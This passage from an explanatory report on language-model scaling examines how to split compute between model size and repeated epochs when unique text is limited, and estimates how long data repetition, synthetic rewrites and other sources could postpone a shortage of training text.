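| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Four-constant penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Four-constant penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

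The largest model performed best every time. For a 700-million-parameter model trained for five epochs on 500 million unique tokens, using twice the compute to double the epochs raised the loss by 0.10 nats. Using it to triple the model's size, while cutting the epochs to three, lowered the loss by 0.04 nats.

The effective-data recommendations match constants fitted to the new runs, so these runs don't test the original advice of Muennighoff and colleagues. In the new fit, the discount on parameters had again almost vanished, which is why the effective-data formula chose larger models than the Chinchilla law here and a smaller one in the 25-billion-token test.

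The perplexities look reliable, since the paper twice lists a 700-million-parameter model trained for five epochs on 500 million tokens, with perplexities of 18.48 and 18.52. The results on practical tasks are weaker evidence, because the same two entries have average task losses of 1.30 and 1.36 bits per byte, a difference as large as the gap between the competing recommendations.

More compute didn't always help, even when the group followed its own formula. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, the formula gave 5 billion parameters and two epochs, and the resulting model had a perplexity of 18.16. The 2.2-billion-parameter model reached a better perplexity, 17.73, with two thirds of the compute. With 250 million unique tokens, doubling the compute and moving from 700 million parameters to 3 billion raised perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1.

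The formula also predicts such a limit. For 500 million tokens, it predicts the lowest possible loss at about 900 million parameters and 4.3 epochs, or 1.2 × 10^19 operations. If a developer uses more compute than that, the formula's recommended split keeps the increase in loss as small as possible, but using less compute would be better. The 2.2-billion-parameter model did better than this prediction, so the real limit was at a higher amount of compute.

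### Comparing equal budgets directly

Chai and Xiong's results for models trained on a billion unique tokens can be compared without a formula. The table rearranges them so that all runs in a row used about the same compute. Each cell gives the loss in bits per byte, with the model's size in parentheses.

| Compute | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
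| 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.084 (252 million) | 1.060 (127 million) | 1.067 (59 million) | 1.088 (31 million) | 1.131 (14 million) |
| 3 × 10^18 | 1.095 (511 million) | 1.035 (252 million) | 1.032 (127 million) | 1.051 (59 million) | 1.078 (31 million) |
| 6 × 10^18 | 1.070 (1 billion) | 1.028 (511 million) | 1.007 (252 million) | 1.018 (127 million) | 1.044 (59 million) |
| 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.054 (2 billion) | 1.006 (1 billion) | 0.994 (511 million) | 0.999 (252 million) | 1.015 (127 million) |
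| 2.4 × 10^19 | not run | 0.989 (2 billion) | 0.979 (1 billion) | 0.993 (511 million) | 1.008 (252 million) |
| 4.8 × 10^19 | not run | not run | 0.964 (2 billion) | 1.001 (1 billion) | 1.025 (511 million) |

With the smallest budget, two epochs were best. Four were best in every later row, so each further doubling of compute went entirely into a larger model. In the last row, a larger model trained for fewer epochs might have done better, but the sweep stopped at 2 billion parameters.

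Each cell is a single run, and the group left the 511-million-parameter, four-epoch run out of some of its fits. Without that run, eight epochs would be best at 1.2 × 10^19 operations. Chai and Xiong estimate from six budgets that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.70, so size still grows faster than the number of epochs.

This sweep conflicts with their prediction that loss would stop improving at 297 million parameters. They fitted the formula behind it to models with at most 361 million parameters and at least five training tokens per parameter, and limit their conclusion to that range. In the sweep, the best four-epoch runs went from 31 training tokens per parameter down to two, where the loss was still falling.

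### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much text the models processed for their size. In the 25-billion-token test, the two models processed about 20 and 38 tokens per parameter, and at those ratios the smaller one would have been the better choice even with fresh text. Lovelace and colleagues' 2.2-billion-parameter model processed only 0.7 tokens per parameter. At ratios that low, another pass over the data does much more harm, and a larger model is the better use of compute.

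The shape of the penalty also matters. In the simplest formula, the penalty is proportional to (R − 1) × N/U. Because compute fixes N × R, this is equal to

(C/(6U) − N)/U

Most of the penalty therefore doesn't depend on how the developer splits compute between model size and epochs, and only the small N term favours a larger model. Cutting epochs from eight to four and doubling the model size reduces this penalty by 14%. Chai and Xiong's formula is almost the same, so its recommendations stay close to those for fresh text.

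In the four-constant version, the penalty rises more steeply with extra epochs than with extra parameters, so the same change reduces it by 39%. The trained comparisons support this steeper version at their scale. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the simple penalty would be about 900 million parameters and seven epochs. A trained model close to that configuration had a loss 0.087 nats higher than the 2.2-billion-parameter model.

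On the older C4 runs, the simple penalty was only about an eighth as large. With a penalty that small, the best split stays near the one for fresh text until repetition is much heavier, which helps explain why Muennighoff and colleagues found many epochs useful.

Stronger regularisation mainly increases how much compute is useful, and most of the extra compute should still go to a larger model. With strong weight decay and 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' formula gave six epochs at three successive compute budgets, while the model grew from 350 million parameters to 550 million and then 1 billion. Perplexity fell from 22.9 to 21.7 and then 20.3, whereas the extra compute had not helped with ordinary weight decay. Growth also went mostly into size in Kim and colleagues' tuned models, where the best epoch count fell from 16 to 8 as the models grew ninefold.

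The trend doesn't appear in every search. With weight decay fixed at 0.1 and 100 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues found that the best number of epochs was 16 for a model with 140 million parameters, 8 for one with 257 million and 32 for one with 664 million.

Qin and colleagues also recommend fewer epochs for larger models. Their formula, extrapolated well beyond the models they trained, gives four epochs as the best choice only for models of around 3 billion parameters with roughly the usual compute-optimal amount of unique text.

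### Is there a largest useful model?

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that points the other way once a model is large. It adds up three sources of error:

a/N^α + b/(R × U)^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The first two terms represent too few parameters and too little training. The last represents overfitting, and it depends on the size of the model but not on the number of epochs. With unlimited training the middle term disappears, and the other two are lowest when

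N^(α+γ) = α × a × U^δ/(γ × c)

Above that size, a larger model does worse however long it trains, so any further compute should go to epochs.

The advice follows partly from how Bryant and Liu define the loss. They use the lowest validation loss reached during training, so more passes can't increase it. Lovelace and colleagues use the loss at the end of training, which extra passes can increase.

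The formula predicted the results of larger runs better than the alternatives in 16 of 18 tests, but only one of the five published sets of language-model runs included repeated text. The clearest example of a best model size came from handwritten-digit recognition, where about 250,000 parameters worked best for 60,000 images. For language models, the largest useful size depends on regularisation. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay, their models kept improving with size up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens.

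### How much does the exact split matter?

Near the best split, the choice between a larger model and more epochs makes very little difference to the loss. Chai and Xiong calculated what would happen if a developer split compute as if every token were fresh. The models would be up to a fifth smaller than optimal and train for more epochs, but the loss would be at most 0.002 bits per byte higher, a difference too small for the paper's experiments to detect. The calculation covers compute budgets only up to the point where the formula stops predicting improvement.

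In the trained models, loss also changes little with the split between parameters and epochs at moderate compute budgets. With 500 million tokens and 10^19 operations, choosing 550 million parameters and six epochs instead of 700 million and five raised loss by 0.009 nats. In the equal-compute table, moving from four epochs to eight raised loss by 0.005 bits per byte at 1.2 × 10^19 operations and by 0.037 at 4.8 × 10^19. The split therefore matters more when a developer has far more compute than text.

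### Training time and running costs

Training time favours larger models, because a developer can spread a larger model over more chips, while epochs have to run one after another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated data works best with smaller batches than usual, which adds sequential steps. Its fitted formula suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need over 20 years to reach its near-optimal stopping point. That is a very long extrapolation, since one of the paper's main examples is a 153-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens.

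The compute needed to run the finished model is a reason to choose a smaller one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) distinguishes the split with the lowest loss for a given training budget from the split that suits a model in heavy use. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. Chai and Xiong trained two models with 2.4 × 10^19 operations each, one with 1 billion parameters for four epochs and one with 511 million for eight. After about 25 billion tokens of use, the extra compute needed to run the larger model equals the compute used to train it.

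When text is plentiful, a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it longer. A fixed corpus limits this. More epochs couldn't lower the 511-million-parameter model's loss to that of the larger model, although stronger regularisation or distillation from a larger model might.

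## How much further can pretraining grow by repeating data?

Making four passes over the available text instead of one lets a developer use 16 times as much compute for pretraining. At the current growth rate of compute, this postpones a shortage of text by about 1.7 years. The best-known forecast of when text will run out already includes this gain. The gain may also be smaller at the scale where developers would need it. Direct comparisons of the validation loss from repeated and fresh text have only used models of up to about 9 billion parameters, while the models in these calculations have trillions.

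### How much text is there?

The most widely used estimate of how much text is on the web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; updated 2024). It starts from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation allows for the uncertainty in each figure and gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

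They then judged from studies of data filtering that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to performance. To allow for repetition, they multiplied the usable text by three to five. The effective-data formula caps this multiplier at about 15, but reaching the cap would take an impractical number of epochs. The result is an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, gives 300 trillion in its summary *Will we run out of data?*, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

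The effective stock already includes repeats, so multiplying it by four epochs would count the same gain twice. Starting from unique text is safer. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion.

The stock grows by only 0% to 10% a year according to Villalobos and colleagues, whereas training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On these trends, a training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Without the allowance for repetition, this would happen about a year and a half sooner. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI puts dataset growth at 2.7-fold a year and says public text could plausibly run out before 2027. Epoch AI has also published a growth rate of 3.7-fold a year.

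### What four epochs buy

Let τ be the number of training tokens per parameter. A model that makes R passes over U unique tokens then has R × U/τ parameters, and the compute it needs is

C = 6 × R² × U²/τ

Four epochs therefore allow four times the tokens, four times the parameters and 16 times the compute. How long that 16-fold increase lasts depends on how fast compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

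| Epochs | Compute, relative to one pass | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 4-fold | Years at 2.5-fold | Unique tokens per parameter, if τ is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 256 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 1.25 |

The 2.5-fold column matches the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The leading laboratories have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total production once that share is large. Their training runs have also become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers could reach this limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold yearly growth in compute would fall to about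 3.6-fold, and a 16-fold increase would take 2.2 years.

Discounting repeated tokens changes the four-epoch result only a little. If a repeated token is worth 0.85 of a fresh one, as in the largest runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes are worth 3.55 passes' worth of fresh text. Training the four-epoch model on that much fresh text would take 14.2 times the compute of the one-pass run, which is 1.65 years of growth instead of 1.72. If a repeated token is worth only half a fresh one, the multiple is 10, or 1.4 years of growth.

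Eight and sixteen epochs are much less attractive than they appear in the table. With 20 training tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong found that the average repeated token had lost half its value by about the fifth epoch. An eight-epoch run would then use 64 times the original compute to match a run on fresh data that used less than 36 times.

The size of the text stock matters more than how much less repeated text is worth than new text. The compute that a stock can support grows with the square of its size, so the tenfold range in Epoch AI's interval for the stock becomes a hundredfold range in compute, or 2.9 years of growth. Filtering also changes the size of the stock. A developer who keeps 10% of the web instead of 20% can use only a quarter as much compute before the text runs out.

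Methods that save data also increase the usable compute by the square of the saving. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking some of the input has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, which would allow 1.7 times the compute, or four months of growth. The 3.75-fold saving that Kim and colleagues measured for an ensemble would allow 1.6 years of growth, if it held for a corpus half a million times larger than theirs.

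### Does the gain survive in a very large model?

The calculations above assume that a repeated token keeps the same fraction of its value at any scale. The penalty formulas give a much less favourable answer. In the simplest version, the excess loss depends on (R − 1) × N/U, which stays the same when the model and its text grow in proportion. But the improvement from more compute keeps shrinking, so the same penalty cancels a larger share of it.

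Suppose a developer has 100 trillion unique tokens and trains on 20 tokens per parameter. One pass over the data is enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters, and four passes are enough for one with 20 trillion. If all the tokens were fresh, the larger run would lower the loss by 0.013 nats, according to the Chinchilla law with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues. The simple penalty that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to FineWeb adds 0.014 nats for repetition, which would cancel the whole gain. If a repeated token is instead worth 0.85 of a fresh one, repetition adds only about 0.0004 nats, and almost all of the gain remains.

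The FineWeb penalty is probably too large for large models. For Galactica, which had 120 billion parameters and 106 billion unique tokens, it predicts a turning point at 1.4 epochs, but the model kept improving for four. If the penalty is an eighth as large, as the older C4 runs suggest, the turning point comes at about six epochs. For the model with 20 trillion parameters, the smaller penalty moves the turning point from less than one epoch to about 2.6. Galactica's developers also used dropout, weight decay and scientific text, so its success doesn't show that the penalty shrinks with scale.

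All of these figures are long extrapolations. The four-epoch run with 20 trillion parameters would use about 5 × 10^28 operations, 5 million times as many as the four-epoch run with 8.7 billion parameters, and over 2,000 times as much unique text. Until someone compares repeated and fresh text at a much larger scale, the 1.7 years that four epochs could add is better treated as a conditional estimate than a forecast, because it assumes that results from small models carry over to large ones.

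### Training on more tokens per parameter

Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In the formula above, raising τ fivefold means the same text runs out at a fifth of the compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, that happens one year earlier. Villalobos and colleagues also found that training this way brings the shortage forward by a year.

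The next table assumes 100 trillion unique tokens. Its last column starts from 5 × 10^26 operations, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. This is the largest training run Epoch AI lists.

| Training tokens per parameter | Compute for one pass | Compute for four passes | Year when fivefold growth reaches four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 × 10^27 | 4.8 × 10^28 | 2028 |
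| 40 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 2027 |
| 100 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 9.6 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| 240 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 2026 |

These dates are early because they assume that developers spend all their training compute on predicting text. Developers also spend some on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts at tasks, and some on images and video. The largest open models with published token counts have processed tens of trillions of tokens in training, far fewer than the 400 trillion that four passes add up to in each row.

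The table also keeps the number of passes fixed, although a small model can make more passes before overfitting. Substituting z, which is (R − 1) × N/U, into the compute formula gives

C = 6 × U² × z × R/(R − 1)

Once a developer has decided how large a penalty to accept, z is fixed, and the compute they can use depends almost entirely on the amount of unique text. With 20 tokens per parameter, four passes give a z of 0.6 and use 4.8 × 10^28 operations, as the first row shows. With 100 tokens per parameter, reaching the same z takes about eight passes and 4.1 × 10^28 operations. Training a smaller model for longer therefore uses up fresh text sooner, but it hardly changes how much compute a developer can use before overfitting becomes a problem.

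### Mixture-of-experts models need more text

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that mixture-of-experts models will make text run out sooner. Such a model uses only some of its parameters for a given token, and the compute it needs depends on these active parameters. The compute-optimal number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of an ordinary model when one expert in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is. Nesov draws on measurements that appear to come from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of how many experts such models should have.

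*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) supports the direction of this effect. In its experiments, the best sparser models at each compute budget had more total parameters but fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, a model can train on more tokens for the same compute.

Nesov starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the optimum that Meta reported for its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. Six times that is 240, so a run with 4 × 10^27 operations would need

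√(240 × 4 × 10^27/6) = 400 trillion tokens

With 100 trillion unique tokens, that takes four passes. A run with 5 × 10^28 operations, which Nesov thinks possible in 2028 or 2029, would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes. He expects 14 passes to work poorly and thinks developers will use the compute for something else, such as training on video.

Repetition may also do more harm in mixture-of-experts models. Xue and colleagues found that overfitting follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data, based on models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and up to 128 experts. Nesov's model with 400 trillion training tokens would have about 1.7 trillion active parameters and up to 53 trillion in total. Over four passes, z is 0.05 if only the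 active parameters count and 1.6 if all of them do. The second value is well above the 0.6 for an ordinary model trained for four epochs on 20 tokens per parameter, so a formula based on active parameters could badly underestimate the damage.

A commenter on Nesov's essay worried that very large corpora might bear fewer repeats than small ones, because they already contain the same ideas in many different words. Nesov replied that this redundancy is already part of the slow, steady gains that scaling laws describe for new text. In the theoretical work on linear regression, larger datasets instead bear more repeats, but nobody has tested either view on trillions of tokens.

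Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will use about 10^29 operations by 2030. Its report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projects that the web will grow by half by then, which would raise the usable text from 100 trillion tokens to 150 trillion. With that much compute, an ordinary model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need just under four passes over the text, and a mixture-of-experts model trained on 240 tokens per active parameter would need about 13. Repeating data could therefore supply enough text through 2030 for the ordinary model, but probably not for the mixture-of-experts model.

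### What else could developers train on?

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging platforms each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding all of it to the indexed web would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. But using private messages would violate people's privacy, much of the text is low quality, and it belongs to competing companies.

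Estimates of how much data images, audio and video could add vary widely. The 2024 report on scaling through 2030 suggests that they could triple the available data, while *AI in 2030* suggests a tenfold increase or more. If such data were as useful as text, a tripling would support 1.4 years of fivefold annual growth in compute, and a tenfold increase would support 2.9 years. Nobody has established that it is as useful, and Epoch AI points out that models were still weaker on visual questions than on comparable text questions.

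Machine-written text has better experimental support. Kim and colleagues had left open whether rewriting would help if the rewriting model had seen only the same text as its student. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues tested this in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), using 5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They pretrained a rewriting model on these tokens, used it to turn documents into tutorials, tables, question lists or mathematical explanations, and then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text.

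For a model with 3 billion parameters, repeating only the original text raised the loss after three epochs. The best mixture of original text and rewrites did better than repetition alone at every compute budget, and mixtures also did better for smaller models, down to 550 million parameters. The rewriting model had no outside text to draw on, so the gain can't come from extra knowledge.

A rewritten token takes about two thirds more compute than a repeated one if the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained. Reading a document and writing a new version takes about 4N operations per token, on top of the 6N needed to train on the result. The experiment's 5 billion tokens are also 20,000 times fewer than 100 trillion.

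A model trained partly on rewritten text can surpass the model that did the rewriting on some text sources. In a separate test with plentiful text, Roberts and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 32% rewrites, using about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute. The new model had a lower loss than the rewriting model on 10 of 16 text sources, though its average loss was slightly higher, at 0.983 bits per byte against 0.972.

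### Would a shortage of text slow AI progress?

Villalobos and colleagues think that training on public human text can't sustain growth for another decade, but that developers will probably adopt other data sources before growth stops. In a later report, Epoch AI similarly expects there to be enough data for compute to keep growing until 2030.

Much of that confidence rests on reinforcement learning, which needs far less human text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used an estimated tens of millions of human-provided tokens to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions of tokens during that training. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

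Nesov doubted in 2025 that reasoning training could replace pretraining. In a study he cited, reasoning training made models more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but the base models solved more problems when allowed up to several hundred attempts. This suggested that the training mostly brought out abilities the base model already had. Later progress weighs against this pessimism. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other improvements, but it shows that capability can grow quickly by means other than more web text.

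Some researchers expect a different kind of data to become scarce. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, argues that AI systems will need practical expertise that nobody has yet written down, and that collecting it could delay rapid progress by years. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI systems to help invent methods that learn from much less data, and Forethought argues that such a method could learn a job from as few examples as a person needs. Training for more epochs on web pages would do little to settle this disagreement, because those pages don't contain the missing expertise.

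Slower growth in compute would also make text last longer. Nesov expects spending on training to level off around 2028 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Compute would then grow only as fast as chips become cheaper, which he estimates at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 16-fold increase in compute that four epochs allow would take over eight years instead of 1.7, and money would limit pretraining more than the supply of text would.

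Forecasters also can't convert these losses directly into abilities. In two comparisons between models that Lovelace and colleagues trained, the model with the lower perplexity did slightly worse on practical tasks. In one of them, perplexity fell by more than a point while the average task loss rose from 1.38 to 1.40 bits per byte. In the example with 100 trillion tokens, 16 times the compute lowers the predicted loss by only 0.013 nats even when all the text is fresh. A forecaster can't tell from that figure alone whether the larger model would be slightly or much more useful, or how much of the difference would be lost by repeating data.
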